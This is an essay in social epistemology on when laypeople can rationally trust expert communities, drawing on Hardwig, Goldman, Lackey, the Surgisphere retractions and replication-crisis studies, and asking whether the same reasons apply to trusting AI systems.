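# Trusting Expert Communities and Trusting AI: Does the Same Justification Apply?

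## Why is it rational to believe experts whose work you cannot check?

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study of the question and would not know how to judge one. They believe it because doctors and epidemiologists do. Philosophers use the term epistemic dependence for believing something because someone else has the evidence for it, without having that evidence or being able to assess it oneself. Nearly everyone depends on others like this for most of their beliefs about medicine, physics or the inside of a car engine. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through one another, tries to work out when such dependence is reasonable. The same question now arises about AI systems, because people ask them medical, legal and scientific questions and believe answers they cannot check. It is natural to suppose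 that the reasons for believing doctors also apply to AI systems, but testing this requires first establishing what those reasons are.

A layperson is anyone who lacks the knowledge to judge a claim in a given field, so a cardiologist is a layperson about particle physics. An expert community is a group of specialists who train, examine, criticise and correct one another in one field. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true; a patient can reasonably believe a careful doctor who is honestly mistaken. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a justification, either by counting against the belief or by showing that its source is unreliable. Goldman (2001) gives an example of an unreliable source in *Experts*. A driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby call out the make and colour of each passing car, and has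 some reason to believe what he hears. He then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He no longer has that reason to believe the descriptions, even though he has learned nothing about the colour of any car.

### Hardwig's argument

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having evidence for them, beginning with the link between smoking and lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them. To address whether the beliefs were therefore irrational, he gives an argument about two people, A and B, and a proposition p.

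1. A has carried out the inquiry that p calls for, and so has good reasons (evidence) to believe p.
2. B has not, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p.
3. So B has good reasons to believe p.

The argument depends on the step from 2 to 3, and Hardwig defends that step in the hardest case he can. He supposes that B has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and perhaps could never become competent. (He gives himself as an example, since he could not master the first-year calculus he would need to follow the evidence for relativity.) B cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig still thinks that B's belief is rational. He argues that in any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If only one's own evidence counted, then the more a culture knew, the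 less rational its members would be, which is absurd.

Hardwig also thought that B's reasons for believing p are not evidence for p. The case against smoking does not get stronger when another smoker learns that oncologists have studied it. And a chain of people who each rely on the next has to end with someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a fact about lungs by asking who believes what. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disagrees and counts B's good reason to trust A as evidence for p. According to Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, recent work has also moved toward this view, on the grounds that a reliable person's word is evidence in the ordinary sense. Almassi and the recent work are probably right about the word "evidence". But the point about the chain still holds because, as Hardwig noted in a footnote, B's reasons depend on A's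 whatever we call them. If nobody in the chain gathered the evidence, B may still be reasonable in believing p, but the belief will be true only by luck.

Hardwig also argued, against Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself, that a layperson who refuses to defer to experts is usually less rational for it. He thought a person could become independent of experts in a few chosen subjects, but anyone who tried to do so in every subject would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. Checking up on an expert does not restore independence. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other physicians about her, but then the patient is also relying on their judgement. The patient may raise objections, and one may even be devastating, but it takes someone with the training to tell. A rational patient may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still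 seems good to him. When experts are divided, the layperson does best to suspend belief.

The exceptions to this deference concern the expert rather than the subject. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, who is lying or will not admit a mistake, or who is covering for colleagues. Hardwig noticed that such charges matter much less between specialists. Colleagues can test a biased researcher's arguments on their merits and will eventually find him out. A layperson cannot test the arguments, so has to care a great deal about who is making them.

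Experts also have to rely on other experts whose work they cannot check. Hardwig's example is a paper in *Physical Review Letters* on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. It was three and a half pages long and had 99 authors. One of them, the physicist William Bugg, told Hardwig that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five geographic groups, went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that showed charm. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

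So no single author could vouch for the whole paper, but it would be strange to deny that physicists know the result. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the community is the knower and its members may only say "we know". He thought the second view might be easier to accept, because it preserves the old requirement that whoever knows a thing understands it and has the evidence. On either view, someone who believes the paper relies far more on how a large number of people work together than on any one of them.

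In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig asked what gives B good reasons for believing in A. According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, his answer was A's character. A must be honest, competent in the field, conscientious and able to judge the limits of A's own knowledge. A rival account appeals to incentives, holding that if a field catches and punishes its cheats, self-interest will keep even a scoundrel accurate. Hardwig conceded that better institutions could reduce the need for good character, but he denied that they could be "people-proof". The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold, whose work Rolin discusses, adds that the incentive account assumes that fraud always comes to light and that effective punishment always follows, and neither is true. Rolin favours combining the two accounts. That seems right, though laypeople's reasons for trust probably come mostly from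 institutions, since hardly anyone knows an epidemiologist well enough to judge her character.

### Trust that is not blind

In the 1991 paper, Hardwig described this kind of trust as blind. Goldman objected that it is hard to see how blind trust could be rational. The expert's reasons for believing p, which Goldman calls R, are the studies, the statistics and the steps from one to the other. The layperson usually lacks R but may have different reasons, R*, for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or better ones than a rival who disagrees. Suppose someone in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. A layperson has more reason to believe it if the speaker is a mathematics professor they know than if the speaker is a nine-year-old child, and they can tell which it is without doing any mathematics.

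Hardwig's formula already required reasons to trust the expert, so the disagreement is mostly over how many such reasons a layperson can get. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between two experts who contradict each other.

1. The arguments the experts give. A layperson cannot judge most of the premises, but can notice that one expert has a rebuttal to every point while the other leaves points unanswered. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of greater knowledge, and a delicate one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.
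2. Agreement from other experts. Numbers add weight only if the experts are at least partly independent, which means that one would sometimes avoid an error when another makes it. The disciples of a guru add nothing to the guru's word, as Goldman proves with a little probability theory.
3. Appraisals by people who can judge experts, including the appraisals behind degrees and professional accreditation. Goldman regards these as agreement at one remove, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept.
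4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions; of those with drug companies as sponsors, 5 percent did.
5. Track record, meaning the expert's past answers compared with what later proved true.

A layperson can often discover an individual expert's financial interests fairly easily. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder to spot, because the other experts a layperson might consult share it. Such a bias also undermines the evidence from expert agreement and credentials.

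Goldman suspects that track record may be the best evidence of the five, but a layperson who can check an expert's past answers would seem not to need the expert. He answers that a layperson may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who has no idea what is wrong with the engine can tell whether it runs after the repair. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, so a long run of successes is unlikely to be luck. Once laypeople have verified some experts in this way, they have grounds for believing the people those experts train and vouch for.

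Worsnip is less hopeful, and stresses that checking a track record often takes the expertise that the layperson lacks. Anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens or an engine runs, but ordinary observers cannot see that smoking causes cancer, because they see only that some smokers fall ill and others live to ninety. The harder a claim is for laypeople to observe directly, the more they have to rely on Goldman's other kinds of evidence, which depend heavily on how the expert community behaves. Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

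### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Once a layperson has found an expert worth believing, she must still decide what to do with her own opinions on the subject. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), holds that the expert's belief should replace them. This view is called preemption, and Lackey explains it in detail in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before arguing against it. The layperson does not forget her other reasons, but they no longer count toward what she believes. In the same way, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the light against her hurry. A review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a companion condition, that if the authority had believed something else, the layperson would have had the same reason to believe that instead.

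The main argument for preemption, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about error rates. Suppose a patient is wrong about medicine more often than her doctor. If she forms her own opinion first and then gives the doctor's some extra weight, she will still sometimes overrule the doctor, and in those cases she will be wrong at her own, higher rate. She can reduce her errors to the doctor's level only by letting the doctor's judgement replace hers. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which subjects guess whether a light will flash green, which it does 75 percent of the time, or red. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75 percent of the time. Humans tend to match the frequencies, guessing green 75 percent of the time. If their guesses are otherwise random, they will be right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

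Lackey thinks that this proves much less than it seems to. A patient who gave the doctor's word enough weight to outweigh her own reasons every time would be right exactly as often as one who let it replace them. A patient who followed the doctor except when she knew the doctor to be wrong would do better than either. Outrageous advice raises another problem. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient may at that point stop regarding him as an authority. But the patient can recognise the prescription as mad only by comparing it with other things she knows, which looks very much like weighing his advice against her own reasons. People raised in a cult might never recognise such advice as mad, because the cult has shaped their sense of who is an authority. Lackey's most serious charge may be that reasons which cannot be weighed together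 with other evidence cannot be overridden by it either, so beliefs based on them would be immune to defeaters.

 A belief of that kind would hardly count as rational.

Lackey proposes that laypeople treat experts as advisors, as jurors do when they weigh an expert witness's testimony along with everything else in the trial. An advisor's word may count for a great deal, but the advisor must also be able to explain it. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda has seen none of the test results. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey grants that Matilda knows it. Even so, Matilda should not give the diagnosis as an expert, because she could not answer if the patient asked what the scan showed or what else he might have.

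Philosophers still disagree about preemption. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports that the philosopher Thomas Grundmann defends it by arguing that laypeople can reject a supposed authority without knowing the field, for instance because other authorities disagree or the argument contains a logical mistake. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* takes the middle position that laypeople should neither always preempt nor always refuse to. Worsnip finds preemption most plausible where nearly all the experts agree, or where the layperson is not competent to interpret the evidence, as most people are not with raw climate data. He adds that widespread deference has a drawback, because people who always defer may never develop the abilities whose absence made them defer.

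Lackey's argument seems stronger in principle, but in practice a layperson who cannot read climate data should give her own reading of it almost no weight. Both Zagzebski and Lackey require some reason for treating a person as an expert. Zagzebski requires the layperson to judge conscientiously that she will do better by believing the authority than by working things out herself, while Lackey requires her to have evidence that the advisor is reliable.

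### Five conditions

The literature suggests five conditions under which a layperson can reasonably believe an expert community. The list summarizes points made by several philosophers, none of whom gives the list itself.

1. Competence. The experts have done the sustained inquiry that their claims call for, and it makes them more likely to be right than other people. Hardwig and Goldman both build this into their idea of an expert.
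2. Independent checking. Other people who are able to find a mistake look for one, and do not simply repeat what they have heard. Hardwig's confidence that colleagues will find out a biased researcher rests on this, as does Goldman's requirement of partial independence.
3. Answerability. Whoever makes an error can be identified, must correct it and bears a cost for it. The penalties for fraud that Rolin discusses belong here, and so does Lackey's demand that an expert be in a position to meet challenges.
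4. No shared distorting interest. The experts do not all stand to gain from the same mistake. If they do, their agreement is worth much less.
5. Public evidence that the first four conditions hold. A community might be competent and honest without outsiders having any way to tell, and then their belief in it would be a lucky guess. Credentials are the usual evidence, and Rolin cites the sociologist Stephen Turner's comparison of them to goods in a market, which works well only if no single body has a monopoly on issuing them.

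These conditions come in degrees, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. A village mechanic with no colleagues or certificates may deserve complete confidence if the cars he repairs keep running, because his customers can see that and hardly need anyone else to check his work. Checking and answerability matter far more when experts make claims about lung cancer, because laypeople cannot see for themselves whether those claims are right.

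### The argument from precedent

The argument below for extending the same trust to AI builds on this account. It reconstructs a familiar line of thought rather than any one author's formulation.

1. People rationally depend on experts whose work they cannot check.
2. Dependence on AI systems is dependence of the same kind.
3. So people can rationally depend on AI systems whose work they cannot check.

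The argument counts against the common complaint that we should not believe an AI system because we cannot follow how it reached its answer. Someone who refused to believe it solely for that reason would also have to stop believing her oncologist, whose reasons she cannot follow any more than Hardwig's B could follow A's.

But "of the same kind" can mean two things. If it means only that the believer lacks the evidence, premise 2 is true but the conclusion does not follow, since people who believe horoscopes also lack the evidence. If it means that the two cases share whatever makes it rational to believe experts, the conclusion follows, but premise 2 becomes the substantial claim that AI systems, together with the people and institutions around them, satisfy the five conditions or have something that serves the same purpose. The following sections test that claim. Premise 1 needs some attention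 first, because it holds only to the extent that human expert communities actually meet the conditions. If premise 2 is false, AI systems might still be accurate, and people might still have good reasons to believe them, but those reasons could not rest on the precedent of human experts. They would need another basis, such as a track record that users can see for themselves.

The conditions for trusting experts could apply either to an AI system itself or to the people who build and test it. Jäger observes that the instruments and theories people speak of as having authority are products of human inquiry, so the authority of persons is arguably more basic. Someone who believes a thermometer is in effect relying on the people who made and calibrated it. If AI systems are like thermometers in this respect, their developers and testers have to be competent, open to checking and answerable for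 mistakes. If an AI system instead takes the place of A in Hardwig's argument, as the one who did the inquiry and has the reasons, the system itself has to meet those conditions, and it is much less clear what it would mean for a system to answer for an error.

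## How do expert communities check their members and answer for errors?

Hardwig based trust on the expert's character, but even colleagues find it hard to get evidence about that. Rolin points out that scientists choosing a collaborator can look at past results for signs of competence, but must take the person's honesty largely for granted. If laypeople had to investigate every expert from scratch, deciding whom to believe could take as long as studying the subject. A patient who has reason to think that hospitals check their surgeons can skip most of that work.

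Good character also doesn't protect against honest mistakes. A careful researcher who misreads her data will report the wrong result in good faith, and somebody else has to find the error. So the reliability of an expert's claim depends heavily on how other people check it, and on what happened to the expert before she made it.

### The checks a medical claim meets

The checks below are listed roughly in the order they apply to a medical claim and the person making it. Most other sciences have the first six.

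| Check | Who checks | What they can see | What it costs to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and credentials | Supervisors and examiners | Years of a trainee's work at first hand | Failure or dismissal |
| Peer review | An editor and a few specialists | The manuscript, seldom the raw data | A private rejection, after which the authors can try another journal |
| Open criticism | Any competent reader | The published paper and any data the authors share | Public embarrassment |
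| Replication | Other research teams | Whether the result appears again in new data | The claim itself, though an honest author loses little else |
| Correction and retraction | Editors, authors, sometimes universities | The records that the authors hand over | A permanent notice on the paper |
| Reputation | Colleagues, employers, funders | The person's whole public record | Jobs, grants and invitations |
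| Licensing | Medical boards | Patient records and testimony that they can demand | Fines, suspension or loss of the licence |
| Malpractice suits | Courts, when a patient sues | Records and the evidence of expert witnesses | Damages, which an insurer usually pays |

Supervisors probably see more of a trainee's work than anyone who assesses the trainee later. Leefmann and Lesle argue in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust* that people can acquire expertise only through constant contact with an expert community, because much of it is tacit skill. This contact also lets the community watch them work. But after years of observation, the degree shows only that the trainee passed and omits any doubts the supervisor had.

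Peer reviewers see much less. In MDedge's *Could the Surgisphere Lancet and NEJM retractions debacle happen again?*, Mario Malički, who studies scholarly publishing, says that ideally reviewers would inspect the raw data or a university would certify that it had, but neither happens in practice. Frost-Arnold, cited in Rolin's survey, says that reviewers judge whether a paper is original, significant and well argued, and that the process wasn't designed to audit every stage of the research. Reviewers are also usually anonymous, so one who lets a bad paper through rarely suffers for it. Rolin therefore thinks a field also needs places to criticise published papers and incentives to do so.

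Replication is a stronger test, but scientists cannot repeat every study, and Rolin notes that a new finding does more for a career than confirming an old one. The share of replications that succeed also varies by field. Sometimes a larger study tests an earlier finding instead. In Retraction Watch's *A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial* (2020), the French pharmacologist Christian Funck-Brentano recalls publishing a paper in 1988 that called the heart drug encainide promising. A year later, a study found that patients on the drug died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Many people had called that study unethical at the planning stage, presumably because they already believed the drug worked. Funck-Brentano's paper had rested on solid data for its time, and he now uses the episode in his teaching.

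Retraction is harsher, although journals retract papers to correct the record rather than to punish anyone. Most retractions in biomedicine involve misconduct, so an honest author has reason to dread one. *The Lancet* and the JAMA journals sometimes let authors retract a flawed article and publish a corrected version in its place. Researchers can lose their reputation even when nobody finds that they cheated. KQED reported that Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, would resign after a review of his research. The reviewing panel rejected the most serious allegation, about fraud in a 2009 paper, and found no evidence that he had known of the paper's lack of rigour, but it did find multiple problems in the work.

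Medicine adds checks backed by law, partly because patients are poorly placed to judge their own treatment. Leefmann and Lesle observe that a patient may recover because the doctor guessed luckily or for some other reason. A medical board can examine the records of many patients and, unlike a journal editor, can compel the people it investigates to answer questions. According to the State Medical Board of Ohio's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), its options range from dismissing a case to permanently revoking a licence, with fines of up to $20,000. In May 2023 it permanently revoked a physician's licence and imposed a $20,000 fine over the care of five patients. Its *Formal Action Report* (2023) records that in August it suspended another doctor indefinitely for failing to respond to its investigators.

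### Why mutual checking might work

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in a 1942 essay on the norms of science. One norm was organised scepticism, the expectation that scientists will withhold judgement on a claim until they have examined it by logical and empirical standards. Merton thought fraud was rare in science. He doubted that scientists were unusually virtuous, and thought a better explanation was that other experts scrutinised their work so closely.

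Scrutiny can still miss an error if everyone doing it makes the same assumption. Helen Longino addressed this problem in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and people who share an assumption may not notice that they are making it. She therefore set out four conditions for effective criticism:

1. There are recognised places to publish criticism, and the field values it.
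2. Critics and defenders share some standards, so that a criticism can count against a view by the defender's own lights.
3. The community responds, and its beliefs change over time because of the criticism.
4. Intellectual authority is equal among qualified members, so that nobody's view wins through power or loses because of who holds it.

The fourth condition matters because the people a field ignores may be the ones who would have questioned its assumptions. Longino thinks a community's agreement should not be called objective if the community reached it by disregarding some of its members.

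Neither Merton's norm nor Longino's conditions explain why a busy scientist would spend months on an unpopular idea or on someone else's mistake. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that ambition is much of the reason. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) uses simple mathematical models of scientists choosing between rival methods. Suppose that 100 scientists can choose between two approaches to a problem, and that even with a small team, approach A has an 80 percent chance of success and approach B a 40 percent chance. If everyone picks the approach more likely to work, nobody tries B. But suppose they want the credit for solving the problem, and everyone on a successful team is equally likely to get it. With all 100 on A, each has a 0.8 percent chance of getting the credit. If ten people moved to B, each of them would have a 4 percent chance. Scientists gain by moving until the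 chances are equal, when 0.8/n = 0.4/(100 − n), where n is the number working on A. That leaves about 67 on A and 33 on B. (The example ignores the possibility that both approaches succeed.) A community of people who want credit can therefore divide its effort better than one whose members all choose the approach most likely to work.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first because a second discovery of the same thing adds almost nothing for society. On his account, this rule ties rewards to social benefits and draws scientists toward the approaches where they are likely to contribute most. Competition for credit can also reward finding mistakes, since a scientist who overturns a famous result may become famous. But the incentive is much weaker for obscure results, and scientists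 who confirm a result get little credit.

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that a scientific consensus deserves outsiders' trust because the claim has survived attempts by a diverse group of experts to find fault with it. One of her examples of science going wrong is the nineteenth-century theory that higher education would damage women's reproductive health. The physician Mary Putnam Jacobi collected evidence against it at a time when the profession had few women and gave them little authority. Oreskes thinks such cases are a reason to ask how a consensus came about, but that they don't discredit every consensus. Rolin reports a similar test from the philosopher Boaz Miller, who thinks agreement is likely to reflect knowledge when varied lines of evidence support it and the people who agree are socially diverse but share standards of evidence.

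These accounts describe the conditions a community must meet for its checking to work, but not how often real communities meet them. In 2020 two leading medical journals published papers that put nearly all of the checks to the test within about a month.

### The Surgisphere papers

Surgisphere was a small Illinois company that the surgeon Sapan Desai founded in 2008 to sell medical textbooks. By 2020 it claimed to own a vast database of hospital records. On 1 May the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a paper that used the database to conclude that certain common heart and blood-pressure drugs did not harm patients with COVID-19. On 22 May *The Lancet* published another, on the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, which some people were promoting as treatments for the disease. According to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*, the second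 paper covered more than 96,000 patients and found that the drugs had no benefit and were associated with a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization paused a major trial as a result, according to Research Professional News' *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues*.

Critics began questioning the data almost at once. On 28 May a group of scientists and clinicians sent *The Lancet*'s editor an open letter, which more than 200 people endorsed. They thought the numbers of cases and deaths and the amount of detail were implausible. The dataset placed an Asian hospital in Australia. One signatory, Adrian Hernandez of the Duke Clinical Research Institute, found it most suspicious that a database covering more than 600 hospitals could exist without anyone in the field knowing about it.

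The authors with no ties to Surgisphere then commissioned an independent audit, according to a *Lancet* statement quoted by ContagionLive. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset or its contracts with hospitals, citing confidentiality agreements. By 3 June both journals had published warnings about the papers, and the WHO restarted its trial that day. Offord's *Lancet, NEJM Retract Surgisphere Studies on COVID-19 Patients* reports that on 4 June every author of the *Lancet* paper except Desai asked the journal to retract it, because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". *NEJM* retracted its paper the same day. According to the retraction notice, which The Hospitalist reprinted, not all of the authors could see the raw data.

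Several checks had failed before the public saw either paper. Desai had a medical degree, a doctorate and years of surgical training. Former colleagues later told the *New York Times* that they could not rely on what he told them, and supervisors at a Texas hospital had asked for him to be expelled from a training programme. The department's chairman intervened and Desai graduated. The co-authors had not verified the data, and the reviewers at two journals approved the papers. Funck-Brentano co-wrote an approving editorial for *The Lancet*. He had once recommended rejecting a paper based on a telephone survey of doctors, so he did think about where data came from, but he told Retraction Watch that he had trusted this database because the paper described it as meeting international and American regulatory standards.

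Hardwig's point about chains of trust applies here. The WHO relied on *The Lancet*, which relied on its reviewers and the authors, who relied on Surgisphere, and nobody outside the company had examined the evidence. *The Lancet*'s editor, Richard Horton, later called the paper a fabrication. Its conclusion that hydroxychloroquine did not help may still have been right. MDedge reports that the WHO ended the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial because a preliminary analysis showed no benefit. Anyone who believed this because of the Surgisphere paper was right by luck.

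Open criticism led *The Lancet* to retract its paper 13 days after publishing it. But an earlier paper based on the same database had already been out for three weeks when the *Lancet* paper appeared, and Funck-Brentano says that nobody criticised it in that time. He thought the second paper drew criticism because it was about hydroxychloroquine, which was "like a religion for some people". One early critic, James Todaro, was a doctor who had promoted the drug. He pointed out that Desai had published dozens of papers but had apparently never used his enormous database before the pandemic. Other people could check this for themselves, so it was useful whatever Todaro's motives, as Hardwig would expect. Journalists at *The Guardian* didn't need medical training to find that hospitals which had supposedly supplied data had never heard of Surgisphere.

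The people involved answered for the error unevenly. In a statement published by The Rheumatologist, the lead author, Harvard cardiologist Mandeep Mehra, apologised and said he had not done enough to make sure the data source was suitable. Another author's appointment at the University of Utah ended within days. Funck-Brentano had to retract his editorial and published a replacement in July. In September *The Lancet* changed its rules to require more than one author to see and verify the data. The anonymous reviewers did not have to account for themselves in public.

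Nation's *Covid-19* reports that Desai did not join the *Lancet* retraction and declined to comment. Offord's *Physician Behind Surgisphere Scandal Switches Medical Licenses* reports that he had inactivated his Illinois medical licence while malpractice suits against him were pending there, and had obtained one in Ohio. He soon asked Ohio to inactivate that one too. The State Medical Board of Ohio's *Formal Action Report* (2023) states that the board notified him in May 2023 of allegations that he had ignored its investigators and subpoenas, but the report does not give the subject of the investigation. Frost-Arnold observes that scientific institutions can usually enforce discipline only locally, which seems to be true of medical licensing as well, at least when a doctor can move between states.

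### What a layperson can see

On 23 May 2020, a layperson using Goldman's five kinds of evidence would have found little wrong with the hydroxychloroquine paper. A Harvard professor had led it, a famous journal had published it and an independent expert had praised it. These seemingly separate reasons for confidence all rested on the same unexamined database. By 3 June, the same person could have read the open letter and the journals' warnings without understanding any of the statistics.

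Rolin describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's list of warning signs that laypeople can look for, such as experts evading peer review, refusing to share data or repeating claims after others have refuted them. Surgisphere's refusal of an audit was such a sign. Laypeople can also look up an expert's qualifications and publications, and in Ohio they can read the board's disciplinary reports. They may also know how a profession has treated people like them. Rolin cites Naomi Scheman's argument that people wronged by scientific institutions can have good reason to withhold trust even from honest and competent researchers.

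Outsiders cannot see much of the checking. The critics had to ask *The Lancet* to publish the reviewers' comments, and the doubts of Desai's supervisors became public only after the scandal. Malički advises governments to have their own experts review a study before basing policy on it. Most laypeople cannot do that, but they can often wait to see whether a new claim survives criticism. They can also give more weight to an old claim if rivals would have benefited from overturning it. They learn less by waiting when nobody is looking for mistakes. The paper on heart drugs attracted no more criticism in its first three weeks than a sound paper would have.

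## How often do expert communities catch their own mistakes?

The Surgisphere papers received unusually close scrutiny, so they don't show how well checking works on ordinary papers. To learn that, researchers have to pick published findings that nobody has singled out for suspicion, repeat the studies with new data and count how many results recur. Several large teams have done this, mostly in the social sciences, and often only about half of the findings held up. Psychologists call this the replication crisis. These replications test two of the five conditions, independent checking and answerability, because the original findings had all passed peer review and few of their authors had corrected anything.

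### How false findings get into journals

A field can publish many false findings without any fraud. Researchers usually count a result as positive if it is statistically significant, which by convention means that a result at least as strong would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect. This threshold limits false alarms among the hypotheses researchers test, but not the share of published results that are false, which also depends on how many of the hypotheses were true (the prior) and on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect.

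Suppose that researchers in some field test 1,000 hypotheses, that 100 of these are true, and that every study has 80 percent power.

1. The researchers detect 80 of the 100 true effects.
2. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 5 percent (45) produce significant results by chance.
3. The field now has 125 positive findings. Of these, 80 are true, or 64 percent.

In general, the share of positive findings that are true is (power × prior) / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior)).

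Small samples reduce power. At 35 percent power, the field would detect only 35 true effects alongside the same 45 false positives, so 44 percent of its positive findings would be true. Selective reporting lowers that share further. A researcher with a disappointing result might drop participants whose data don't fit, try another outcome measure or write up whichever comparison happened to work. If this turned one in ten of the negative results into positive ones, only about 24 percent of the positive findings would be true. Publication bias, the preference of journals and authors for positive results, would then keep most of the 828 remaining negative results out of print, so readers might have less reason to doubt the positive ones.

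John Ioannidis used a calculation like this in a 2005 essay to argue that most published research findings are false. His conclusion depends heavily on the inputs, which nobody knows for a whole field. If half the hypotheses are true, studies have 90 percent power, and researchers report everything, about 95 percent of positive findings are true.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 55 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant (correlations run from −1 to 1). If the real correlation is 0.2, every significant result from a study of that size will overstate it.

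### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) provided the first systematic evidence for psychology. A team of 270 researchers repeated 100 studies published in 2008 in three leading journals. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and registered each plan publicly. Of the original studies, 97 had reported positive results. If all of these had been true and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should also have been statistically significant, but only 35 were. On average, the replications found effects about half as large as the original ones. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology.

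Economists did somewhat better. Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments and got a significant result in the same direction for 11. A related project repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the two most prestigious general journals, using samples about five times as large as the originals. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that organises and promotes replications, reports in *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) that 13 succeeded.

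The largest project so far is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026), tested claims from 164 papers in fields from business to sociology. About half replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, and for roughly one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite pattern. The differences between disciplines were small enough to be due to chance.

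Laboratory biology may have similar problems. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative had 56 laboratories repeat experiments that used three common methods, including a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The typical difference between two groups was 80 percent in the original experiments and 8 percent in the replications. But almost every laboratory departed from its registered plan, and a committee that had not seen the results threw out 53 of the 143 replications. The data were also noisier than the organisers had expected, so some replications could easily have missed a real effect. The success rate was 20 percent, or 26 percent counting only the experiments with adequate power.

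| Project | What it repeated | Significant again, in the same direction | By other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | 36% | 39–68% |
| Camerer and colleagues | 18 economics experiments | 61% | 67–78% |
| *Nature* and *Science* project | 21 social science experiments | 62% | 57–67% |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 social and behavioural science papers | 49% | 29–75% |
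| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 45 biomedical experiments | 20% | 22–44% |

The last column varies so much because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as success. Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.40 and a much larger replication finds 0.15. The replication is a success if the aim was to confirm that there is any effect, but a failure if the aim was to confirm its original size. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures to their results. The highest figure, 75 percent, came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original positive result a second time. Measures that require the two effects to be about the same size gave some of the lowest figures, partly because a replication also fails them if its effect is much larger than the original.

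The projects also replicated almost only positive findings, and results chosen for being positive tend to shrink when retested, even if nobody did anything wrong. A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes the case of Fritz Strack, a German psychologist who had reported that people find cartoons funnier when they are made to smile. A joint replication in 2016 used the same cartoons and could not reproduce the result. Strack replied that the new participants knew they were being filmed, which might have changed how they behaved. Successful replications can also mislead, since a second study may have the same design flaw as the first. Tyner and colleagues conclude that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". That seems right, because a replication rate of 50 percent would do little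 harm if readers gave new findings about an even chance of holding up.

### What checkers could see

Critics can also reanalyze the original data, which takes less work than repeating a study, if they can get the data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE researchers looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for only 24 percent, so even a determined critic would have struggled to check the calculations in most of these papers. The researchers then tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers. They got at least approximately the same result 91 percent of the time when the authors had shared both data and code, but 38 percent of the time when the dataset had to be rebuilt from public sources.

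Researchers also make many choices when analysing data, and different choices can give different answers. SCORE gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. About three quarters of the analyses led to the same conclusion as the original paper, while most of the rest found no clear effect. Readers of the original papers would usually have seen only the authors' own analysis.

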